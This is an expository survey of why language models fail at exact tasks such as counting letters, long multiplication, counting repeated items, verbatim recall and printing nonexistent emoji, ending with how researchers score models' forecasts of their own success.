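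Models made more errors on common letters, which Fu and colleagues attribute to those letters repeating more often. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference by building strings of 80 to 100 letters from z, b, r and e in equal proportions. When each letter was its own token and GPT-4o mini wrote out its steps, it counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters are harder to pick out because their vectors also have to represent many other uses. Repetition therefore explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

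For large models, the evidence suggests that letter-counting errors come from failing to add up the letters, or from a habit of giving small numbers, more than from not knowing the spelling. The transfer from r to m in GPT-4o also supports this. The evidence for small models is more mixed, since Amber 6.7B could not spell two-fifths of its tokens. These findings also suggest that a model could use repeated letters to predict its own errors. A word with several repeated letters is more likely to be miscounted than a long word without any, while rare words are about as likely to be miscounted as common ones.

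### The right count inside, the wrong count outside

If a model has a word's spelling but miscounts its letters, its internal vectors may show where the count goes wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in small open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended just before the answer, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the most likely next token was taken as the reply. The models had one pass and could not write out steps.

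The test set had 10,000 items, split evenly among the correct answers 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" for nearly everything, and Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%, mostly because they switched to a different fixed pattern of answers.

Datta and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct count from the vectors in each layer, and tested them on words not used in training. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of all the models, including on items that the model answered wrongly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, so some of the information is evidently lost between the word and the answer.

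To see when the wrong answer takes over, Datta and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers, which shows what the model would have answered had it stopped there. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the last two layers moved probability away from the correct count. One component of the second-last layer removed about 4% of the total probability, and two components of the last layer removed another 9% and 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the loss, about 7.5%, came from one component of the last layer. The researchers call these components "negative circuits" and argue that they replace a correct count with a simple default answer.

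They also gave a model two prompts that differ in the word or the letter, copied internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the original answer came back. Copying in the correct run's values for one part of Qwen's last layer made the answer worse, which supports the idea of late suppression. Many parts each carried a little of the letter information from the word to the answer, and none specialised in it.

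The evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks. The layer-by-layer results are averaged over about 100 items that the model got wrong, and on such items the wrong answer has to overtake the right one at some layer. The informative finding is how late this happens. Defaulting to "1" is also a reasonable guess in ordinary text, where most letters in a word occur once, but it does badly on the balanced test set.

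Probe results can also mislead, because long words tend to contain more copies of any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting word length. Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own counting test. In the first version, probes beat a baseline that saw only simple features of the word, such as its length and set of letters, in just 2 of 16 models. They rebuilt the test so that length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer predicted the answer, and the probes then beat the baseline in 14 of the 16. The models do hold information about letter counts, but less than raw probe scores suggest. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, which removes one shortcut, but they did not check for the effect of word length.

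In the rebuilt tests, the probes were still about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and the gap was similar in small and larger models. These models also answered immediately, after seeing three solved examples. Acharya and colleagues caution that a probe learns from hundreds of labelled examples, so the gap does not measure how much better the model could do with the same information.

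Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between their smallest and largest models and suggest that such errors can even get worse with scale. But their largest model has 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's 17% error rate in the test by Fu and colleagues is far below that of any model of that size. The work by Datta and colleagues does not show whether GPT-4o has weaker suppression, a stronger signal or both. It also does not show whether a model's stated confidence draws on the early layers, where the correct count is still readable, or on the late layers that produce the wrong answer.

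### Building the spelling into the token vectors

Another way to test the importance of spelling is to give it to the model, as Rabe and colleagues did with the small model described earlier. They averaged each token's ordinary vector with a sum of learned vectors, one for each byte in the token (a plain English letter is one byte), each adjusted for its byte's position.

Their spelling test has 5,000 items made from words of 4 to 10 letters, and the model answers in one line after three examples, without written steps. Accuracy on counting more than doubled, but accuracy on finding the letter at a given position, such as the third letter of "banana", rose only from 10.3% to 16.2%. The larger gain on counting makes sense, because a sum over the letters of a token already contains the number of r's in it, while finding the third letter depends on letter order and the lengths of any earlier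 tokens. Both scores remain poor. The ordinary model's 10.3% on positions is roughly what it could have achieved by always naming a common letter such as e.

Rabe and colleagues also report that the change made general training more efficient, equivalent to using about 8% less computation. Itzhak and Levy had found no such benefit. Their model, given spelling information at the start, learned at almost the same rate as one without it. A check by Rabe and colleagues suggests that spelling is not the main reason for the gain in efficiency. When they gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, most of the improvement in next-token prediction remained. The error measure was 2.912 for the ordinary model, 2.897 with correct spellings and 2.901 with random ones. They did not repeat the counting test with random spellings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in counting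 depends on the correct letters.

Neither version could reverse a word. When asked for "wheat" backwards, the models wrote "wheat". Rabe and colleagues explain that reversal takes a procedure for writing the letters one by one in a new order, which better information about the letters does not supply. The design of the vectors probably contributes too. They describe the tokens the model reads, but to write "taehw" the model needs output tokens, whose spelling it has to learn in the ordinary way.

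## Tests of long multiplication and long counts

Counting the r's in a word only requires adding ones and zeros, while long multiplication requires adding products of digits and carrying from one column to the next. The number of products grows with the square of the numbers' length, so two two-digit numbers need four products, two four-digit numbers need 16, and two 15-digit numbers need 225. People use paper for this, but a model that answers immediately has to do all of it inside its layers.

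### Column by column

Here is 47 × 86 as a schoolchild would work it out.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the written digits from the bottom up gives 4042.

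The same procedure works for numbers of any length. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4. If rₖ₋₁ is the carry into column k, the total for that column is

tₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ × bₖ₋ᵢ + rₖ₋₁

where the sum covers every i for which both digits exist, and the carry into the units column is zero. The digit in column k of the answer is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry rₖ is tₖ / 10, rounded down.

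The formula shows why the middle digits are the hardest. The units digit depends only on the units digits of the two numbers. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four single-digit products in its own column and six more that determine the carry, and these ten products involve all eight digits of the two numbers. The next column needs 13 of the 16 products. The leftmost digits also depend on all eight digits in principle, but unlike the middle digits, they can usually be estimated from the leading digits of the two numbers. For example, 4,700 × 8,600 is about 40 million.

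The order of writing makes this worse. A person works from right to left, but a model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the last carry before it has written anything. Changing 86 to 85 changes the product from 4042 to 3995, so the last digit of the question can affect the first digit of the answer. Tokens add to the difficulty. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 4042 into "404" and "2", so a model using it has to work out the first three digits in a single pass.

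### A small network that can do it, and one that can't

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained very small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers units first, so that the carries ran in the same direction as the writing. After ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the products. On average, it got one or two digits wrong in each eight-digit answer.

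The network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost immediately, and the hundreds later. It never learned the digits from thousands to millions. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time, the middle digits of the network's answer responded to only some of the digits they should depend on. A network with 12 layers failed in the same way.

Another two-layer network got every test product right. Bai and colleagues first trained it on examples that included the written working, then removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained, so the finished network wrote no steps. Its first layer paired up digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each column. A third network reached 99% accuracy without training on written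 working, because it was also trained to predict the running total for each column.

Two layers are therefore enough for this size of problem, but ordinary training settles on a solution that handles the easy digits and then stops improving. It is less clear whether large models get stuck in the same way, since they learn arithmetic alongside everything else. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model of two billion parameters levelled off at 95% after further training, so the results from their tiny networks do not set a limit for bigger ones.

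*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently involve long-range dependencies. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. The long-range dependencies appear when the problem is written as a single line of text. This is a good argument against calling multiplication intrinsically hard for neural networks, but it doesn't help language models much, because they read and write lines of text.

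### Accuracy by number of digits

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the OpenAI models of the time on multiplication. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%, and accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew. According to a summary of that work in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 got only 4% right on two four-digit numbers.

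Dziri and colleagues then trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training examples and failed at larger ones, whether the examples showed only the answer or all the working. Training it far past the point where accuracy levelled off did not help either, and cost $50,000 for the version without working. They concluded that instructing a model to write out its steps could not solve the problem. That was reasonable given the models they had, but reasoning models have since made the conclusion out of date.

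In their benchmark *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measured the difficulty of a problem by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 86 is 4 × 4 = 16, and the load of 40 × 80 is 4 × 2 = 8. They fitted a curve of accuracy against load for each model, using problems with loads of up to 100. The table shows the accuracy those curves imply for typed numbers without zeros, and the load at which accuracy falls to 50%.

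| Model | Two 3-digit numbers (load 36) | Two 4-digit numbers (load 64) | Two 5-digit numbers (load 100) | Load at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | under 1% | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | under 1% | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 86% | 18% | under 1% | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 97% | 72% | 8% | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | under 1% | 69 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% | 70 |

The percentages are approximate, because load explained only 38% to 64% of the variation in these models' results. The pattern is still consistent. GPT-5.4 is far newer than GPT-4o, but it handled less than one more digit per number before its accuracy fell to half.

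Accuracy falls steeply because every step has to be right. If a model makes independent mistakes in one step out of a hundred, it completes 16 steps without an error 85% of the time and 225 steps only 10% of the time. Balter and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as images and, where possible, as audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of their errors were in the calculation.

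The number of digits is a simple predictor of failure, which a model could in principle use before starting. It would need to know roughly where its own accuracy collapses, which happens at fewer digits for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.4. Balter and colleagues did not ask the models to predict their failures this way.

### With and without written steps

Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the table because it made no mistakes up to a load of 100. Balter and colleagues had to extend the test to 400, and Gemini's accuracy began to fall at about 360, the load of two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each form of input, while the others took minutes. Its advantage probably comes more from writing out its working than from a better single pass.

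*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared eight leading models, some with extensive reasoning and others with little or none. The tests used numbers with up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals, and the models were told not to use a calculator, code or any other tool. They had to reply with the answer alone, so any working was in the reasoning before the reply. The models with little or no reasoning did very badly on multiplication, with none scoring above 60% on a measure of roughly how much of the answer was right before the first wrong digit. Results improved only when the models could write many reasoning tokens.

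Reasoning therefore improves long multiplication, but the models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. Kreitner and colleagues also warn that they could not see everything the commercial models did, so the scores are upper bounds in case the models used a hidden tool.

Addition is much easier, since each column has only two digits and a carry. In the same tests the models added almost perfectly, with or without much reasoning. But *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports mistakes on longer numbers, in tests of addition with 1 to 100 digits on models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits, even though a reply counted as correct if the right digits appeared anywhere in it. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code avoided the decline in accuracy.

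### Wrong products that look right

When a language model gets a multiplication wrong, its answer is rarely absurd. Dziri and colleagues calculated how well each digit of a product can be predicted from a few digits of the numbers being multiplied. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit can be largely predicted from their first digits. The models had learned these patterns, along with the approximate size of the answer and the number of zeros at the end, and could get all of these right while getting the product wrong.

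In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested five small open models, with between about 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, on almost 17,000 problems of the form "47×86=", with no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on problems with up to two digits per number, but only 26.5% on two three-digit numbers. Gemma 4 E2B fell from 40% on two two-digit numbers to 2.6% on two three-digit numbers. Problems with no carries were easier than problems with many.

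When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. Of its 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd), compared with about 44% expected from guessing. From the ten-thousands column up, most wrong digits were off by exactly one, as they would be if the model had missed a carry or added an extra one.

For 47 × 86, the pattern in the tens column would give an answer such as 4062, which has the right length, first digit and last digit and is within half a percent of the correct answer, 4042. A user who checks only the answer's size and last digit would accept it. It would also pass the test used by Patil and colleagues, who gave seven models algebra problems and counted any answer within 0.5% as correct. That tolerance is sensible for engineering estimates, but it can hide this kind of error on an exact task.

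Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model is more reliable at tracking whether a number is odd or even than at tracking the exact digit. This fits earlier evidence that models represent the rough size of a number separately from its repeating patterns. But the effect was weaker in the two other Qwen models they tested, at 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. They saw only the outputs, so their explanation of what happens inside the Qwen models is a guess.

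Balter and colleagues found a different kind of error when they trained small add-ons that pushed two Qwen models towards a particular calculation method, such as working column by column or rounding and then correcting (49 × 51 as 50² − 1). The add-ons changed whether the answer was correct in 114 of 432 cases for the smaller model and 121 of 432 for the larger. All but five of these changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the errors the researchers could classify, the models had left out one of the partial products. For example, leaving out 7 × 6 = 42 from 47 × 86 gives 4000 instead of 4042, which is again only 1% off.

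Written working does not always reveal the error either. Dziri and colleagues checked the working for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size their trained model had not practised. When the final answer was correct, the working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. They think the model may have memorised some question-and-answer pairs from its original training. A person who saw a correct answer below neat working would assume that the working had produced it.

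### Counting identical items

Multiplication requires several skills, so a failure can come from a wrong product, a missed carry or a forgotten partial result. In the Stanford test of 205 models mentioned earlier, Dai and Fan tested only one operation, adding one. The model sees a row of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and must give the exact number of items. The row gets longer by one item at a time.

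Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, they choose the cut-off that best splits all the answers into a stretch that is mostly right followed by one that is mostly wrong. They accept the cut-off only if separate accuracy rates for the two stretches fit the results clearly better than a single rate. This is more robust than stopping at the first wrong answer, which was nearly always an isolated mistake.

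The median counting capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, on a test that could have gone up to 3,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Every model with a measurable cut-off lost count abruptly, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% within a stretch a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Between the earliest and latest release-year groups, median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold.

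After the cut-off, the wrong answers were again plausible. Some were too low or too high by a round number such as 50 or 100, and others were themselves round numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the cut-off. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words, or with the digits separated, it was still 100 short, so the error did not come from writing out the number.

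Capacity also depends on what the items look like. One leading model counted a's separated by commas up to 89, but a's separated by section signs (§) only up to 19. Someone who could count would find these equally easy. If the model had learned its limit for commas, it would greatly overestimate its limit for section signs. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The choice of model explained 77% of the variation in capacity and the combination only 6%, with the rest due to noise and to models responding differently to the combinations. But among six open models with similar capacities, the combination mattered almost as much as the model.

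The limit is stable for a given model and format, so a model could learn it. When Dai and Fan repeated the test around the cut-off for nine models, the results usually varied by no more than 6%.

Written reasoning, which improved multiplication, did little here. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with it on. Some models did change a lot, including one open model that more than doubled its capacity and another that lost 40%.

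Their explanation is that notes help only if the writer can find the place they refer to. A partial product such as "7 × 80 = 560" names the digits it came from. A note such as "37 so far" doesn't help in a row of identical a's, because nothing in the text marks the 37th one. Written steps did help GPT-4o mini in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but those strings mixed a's and b's, which may have given the model some landmarks. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised capacity above what the plain question achieved. An instruction to number each item, like the one Anthropic gave Claude, may therefore help with the letters of a word but not with a long row of the same letter.

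Patil and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They asked models to add up the same digit repeated up to 300 times. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every length by turning the sum into a multiplication, which required knowing how many digits there were. Their 0.5% margin would allow a count off by one at 300 digits, though not at 100. They also used round lengths such as 25 and 300, so a model that guesses round numbers would do well. Neither point proves that Haiku was guessing, but the test is less strict than Dai and Fan's.

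Dai and Fan asked two models to copy out the row exactly, without counting. Both succeeded up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors. They could copy longer rows than they could count.

### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan also trained probes to read the count at four depths inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For rows that the model could count, the probes recovered the exact number from the early layers between 69% and 96% of the time, and less often from the last layer.

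On rows too long for the models to count correctly, the probes' reading in the early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly than before, and in one of the six models it barely rose at all. In the last layer of all six models, the reading fell as the true count rose. The models therefore kept a rough signal of the row's length after their answers had become wrong, but not the exact count, which the probes couldn't recover at any depth.

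A signal that can be read from a model's internal state may play no part in producing the answer, so Dai and Fan also tested whether changing that state changed the count. They replaced the vectors for the last eight to twelve items of one row with those from a second row, leaving the text unchanged. The models then often continued counting from the second row's total. They did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases for one model, 9 of 20 for another and 7 of 18 for a third. This is good evidence that those models keep a running count in the vectors of the most recent items, at least within their capacity.

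Dai and Fan think that counting measures a broader ability to keep track of a quantity that changes at every step and isn't recorded in the text. An agent working on a long task may need this ability. As evidence, they report that counting capacity correlates with METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, even after adjusting for general ability. But the comparison covers only 24 models, and they found the correlation by screening 66 benchmarks. Adding counting capacity to a general ability score did not clearly improve predictions of the time horizon.

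Dai and Fan say that they have not shown counting to be either necessary or sufficient for long tasks, and they call the broader claim a hypothesis. In May 2026, their paper *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* made a stronger claim. It described tests of over a hundred model variants as explicit evidence that all models "lack open-ended logical generalization". Counting a row of identical symbols is also an artificial task that few users will set, and most of the models are commercial services whose hidden instructions the researchers could not see. Two runs of the full test on the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so a model with a capacity of 60 is not reliably better at counting than one with a capacity of 50.

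## Exact recall of text, names and symbols

When Dai and Fan asked models to copy a row of a's, the prompt contained the whole row. A model reciting a poem or the decimals of π has no text to copy, so every word or digit has to come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

### Why recall fades without a sign

During training, a model predicts the next token at each position in a text, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more likely. A famous line on thousands of web pages gets thousands of these adjustments, while a sentence from a little-quoted book may get only one, and training on later text can undo much of its effect. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) identifies heavy duplication as a frequent cause of word-for-word recall. A model can therefore learn a novel's plot and characters, which reviews and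 summaries repeat in different wordings, without being able to reproduce most of its sentences.

Models often recite boilerplate best. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It did so for many documents, especially software licences and stock text such as a greeting from the genealogy site Ancestry. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss family of models, cites earlier work which found that recall is strongest when the prompt is a document's opening tokens and weakens as the prompt moves away from them.

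Small chances of error compound over a long passage, as they do over the steps of a long multiplication. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right recites 100 tokens without a mistake 37% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. These figures assume that the program running the model picks each token at random according to its probability. With greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most likely token, the model recites the passage without a mistake if the right token ranks first at every step, but not otherwise.

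The first few dozen decimals of π appear on far more web pages than the thousandth does. Suppose a model can recall 600 decimals and a user asks for 1,000. Its training favours another digit at place 601, so it keeps writing digits. About 40 of the last 400 will match by chance, so a user who checks a few may find one that is right. If the model instead skips one digit at place 601 and recalls the rest correctly, every later digit is one place early, and inserting the missing digit would repair the whole string. In both cases the output looks the same before and after the first error.

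### Books that come out almost right

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which "word for word" recall also depends on the copy used for checking. The prompt was a passage from *The Great Gatsby* ending "a faint doubt had occurred to him as to the". The reference copy, from the e-book collection Books3, had a typo in the words that followed. The model had zero probability of reproducing that copy exactly, presumably because the sampling rule excluded tokens as unlikely as the typo. It had a 62.8% probability of producing "quality of his present happiness", which is one edit away from the copy, and an 86.3% probability of producing some version within five edits. An exact-match test would count this as a failure even though the model usually gets the sentence right.

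Language models make errors when they reproduce longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that requiring an exact match is too strict when a commercial model produces thousands or tens of thousands of tokens of a book. The study therefore accepted near-exact text if it was long enough to make memorisation overwhelmingly the most plausible explanation. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model has memorised a book, but it does not identify the wrong words for someone who needs an accurate quotation.

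Developers can also reduce recall on purpose. The Apertus team trained its models with goldfish loss, a method that leaves selected tokens out of the training signal so that the model does not learn an unbroken sequence. When the team tested the models on free e-books from Project Gutenberg that it had deliberately inserted into the training data, word-for-word recall stayed at the baseline level. A model trained this way could have seen a book many times and still be unable to recite it, and it would have to learn about this inability from a source other than the book.

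### Long lists of names

Recall can fail more visibly in lists. *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's open Gemma 4 models, which tend to repeat themselves when a user asks for all 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon or every episode of a television series. Some replies repeat the same text in a tight loop, and in others the entries gradually settle on a single name. The loops occurred in up to 95% of attempts, and rewording the prompt or making most changes to the sampling settings did not stop them.

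The researchers answer yes to the question in their title, but they think changing one neuron will probably not cure such loops in general. If that change can stop a loop, the model probably isn't looping simply because it never learned the names. A list that no longer repeats itself can still contain wrong entries, which are harder to notice than a name printed forty times.

### Reciting text that was not in the training data

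Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, asked whether an exact completion proves that a model trained on the text. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences exactly. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model only on the remaining text.

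When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences. With the strictest filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, it could still complete about 1%.

Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few texts that a model could still complete after filtering and searched the original training data for similar passages. They found near-duplicates of every one, with small differences that had let them slip past the filter. Under weak filtering, the texts that models could still complete included famous quotations. Under strict filtering, they were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular text. The researchers found no case in which a model had reinvented a complex passage, at least at the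 sizes they tested.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts too recent to have been in the training data of Google's Gemma 2 models, including a Google blog post about its quantum chip Willow and a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They generated 2,000 garbled copies of each text and trained existing models further on them. When each token had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, completed Karpathy's post word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too, but cutting the text into short overlapping chunks mostly failed.

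The models had filled the gaps in each copy using the other copies. Liu and colleagues regard this as a counterexample to goldfish loss, and it complicates the Apertus result, because leaving tokens out protects a text less well if the training data contain several versions of it with different tokens missing.

"The model memorised this text" can mean that the text was in the training data or that the model can produce it from a suitable prompt, and either can be true without the other. Liu and colleagues use the word only for what someone can induce a model to generate, without implying that the model contains a retrievable copy of its training data. Even a perfect list of its training documents would not let a model predict what it can recite, because it would fail to reproduce much of the listed text and could complete some passages that do not appear on the list in the same form.

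Liu and colleagues did not ask their models to predict which sequences they would complete. An experiment that did so would have to fix the edition, the prompt, the length and the decoding method, since changing any of these can turn a success into a failure. It would also have to distinguish inability from refusal, because a chatbot may say that it can't quote a novel only because its developer trained it to refuse long copyrighted passages. Researchers have collected such predictions for factual questions, as the next section describes, but knowing who wrote a book is much easier than reproducing a page of it.

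### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

Developers settle a tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model. If a string is common in the text they use to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the model's training data, training hardly ever adjusts the vector for its token, which makes it one of the glitch tokens mentioned earlier. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made these tokens famous in a 2023 blog post named after one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp". When users asked some OpenAI models of the time to repeat that string, the models answered with an unrelated word such as "distribute".

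*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), named after the same string, detects under-trained tokens automatically instead of hunting for odd examples by hand. Automation helps because a vocabulary can have 200,000 entries, most of which nobody would think to try. Each new vocabulary also needs its own search, so the original examples are of little use for judging current models.

Repeating a word is about the easiest exact task, because the answer is in the question and the model needs no spelling, arithmetic or long memory. A forecast based on the type of task would put success near 100%, which would be wrong for a glitch token. The failure comes from a gap in training that isn't apparent from the user's text, since "SolidGoldMagikarp" looks no stranger than many user names that a model copies without trouble.

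### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT and other chatbots said there was one, printed a different animal, apologised and tried again, sometimes many times. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) lists a horse's face, a tropical fish, a dolphin and a spiral shell among the substitutes.

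The false claim that a seahorse emoji exists and the wrong symbol that models produce have different causes. The blogger Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may make the claim because many people misremember such an emoji and write about it, or because so many other sea creatures have emojis that the guess is reasonable. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

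Brian Huang's explanation of the wrong symbol, which Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) reproduces, starts from the last step of a pass. The final layer produces a vector h, and every token t in the vocabulary has an output vector uₜ of the same length. The score of each token is the dot product of the two,

score(t) = h · uₜ = Σⱼ hⱼ × uₜⱼ

and a higher score means a higher probability. To print a fish emoji, the model needs an h close to the output vector for that emoji, which works roughly like adding "fish" to "emoji". Adding "seahorse" to "emoji" produces an equally sensible h, but no token matches it, so the highest score goes to a neighbour such as a fish. (An emoji can take several tokens, but the argument is the same.) According to Spicker, Vogel found this combination in the late layers by reading off the model's working answer layer by layer, the technique that Datta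 and colleagues applied to letter counts.

Once the model has output the wrong emoji, that emoji is part of its input, so it can detect the mismatch and is likely to apologize. But the input still contains the earlier claim that the emoji exists, which makes another attempt likely too, so the model can loop through failed attempts and apologies.

Chatbots that tried to print a seahorse emoji had already got a fact wrong, because Unicode doesn't include one. If they had learned this, they would have had no reason to try. Spicker is therefore wrong that the model has its facts right and lacks only a way to find out which tokens it has. He is right that a model has no direct access to its vocabulary and has to infer from training text which symbols it can print. Spicker also suggests that the final layer carries a signal of how poor the match is, which the last step discards. Such a signal could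 help a model predict its own failures, but he doesn't test the idea.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Google's Gemini and Meta AI correctly described the emoji as a collective false memory. In anonymous comments on the forum Hacker News, one user said that ChatGPT's "thinking" mode took nearly two minutes and then correctly denied that the emoji exists. Another said they asked ChatGPT why language models think there is a seahorse emoji. It gave a sensible explanation, but then added the "fun fact" that Unicode does have one and fell into the usual loop.

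These are single anecdotes, but the second shows how a model can accurately describe a weakness of language models and then exhibit it in the next sentence. The seahorse replies come closer to self-prediction than the letter counts that users posted online, because the chatbot says before trying that it can show the symbol. But the replies give no probability, and the question was about Unicode, not the chatbot's own chances of producing the symbol.

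## Asking models to predict their success before they try

To study how well a model predicts its own success, researchers show it a problem and ask it to estimate, as a number and without solving the problem, how likely it is to succeed. In a separate conversation, they give it the same problem to solve and mark the answer. The separation matters because a model that can see its own forecast may stick to it, just as some chatbots defended a wrong letter count once it was in the conversation.

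### Scoring four forecasts

Here is an invented example in which a model forecasts its success on four multiplications and then attempts them.

| Problem | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 47 × 86 | 0.95 | Solved |
| 312 × 407 | 0.90 | Solved |
| 683 × 279 | 0.90 | Failed |
| 5,738 × 9,264 | 0.60 | Failed |

The forecasts average 3.35 / 4 = 0.84, and the model solved half the problems, so its overconfidence is about 0.34.

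AUROC compares each solved problem with each failed one, which gives four pairs here. The forecast of 0.95 is higher than both forecasts on failed problems. The 0.90 on 312 × 407 is higher than the 0.60 and ties with the other 0.90. With three wins and a tie, AUROC = (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The forecasts are far too high overall, but they mostly rank the problems correctly. Subtracting 0.34 from every forecast would remove the overconfidence and leave the AUROC unchanged.

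A user with a calculator could use that order to decide which products to check. If the user calculates everything with a forecast below 0.95, they avoid all the wrong answers but also check one problem that the model would have solved. With a cut-off of 0.90, they accept the wrong answer to 683 × 279.

Some studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. Here the score is (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.90² + 0.60²) / 4 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which one is weak.

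Four items are far too few for a real test. If the model had solved 683 × 279, its overconfidence would have been 0.09 and its AUROC a perfect 1.

### Arithmetic in 2022

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an early experiment with arithmetic, introduced CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 tasks that includes addition, multiplication, remainders and requests such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 answered each question and then stated its confidence in that answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could predict its success before trying.

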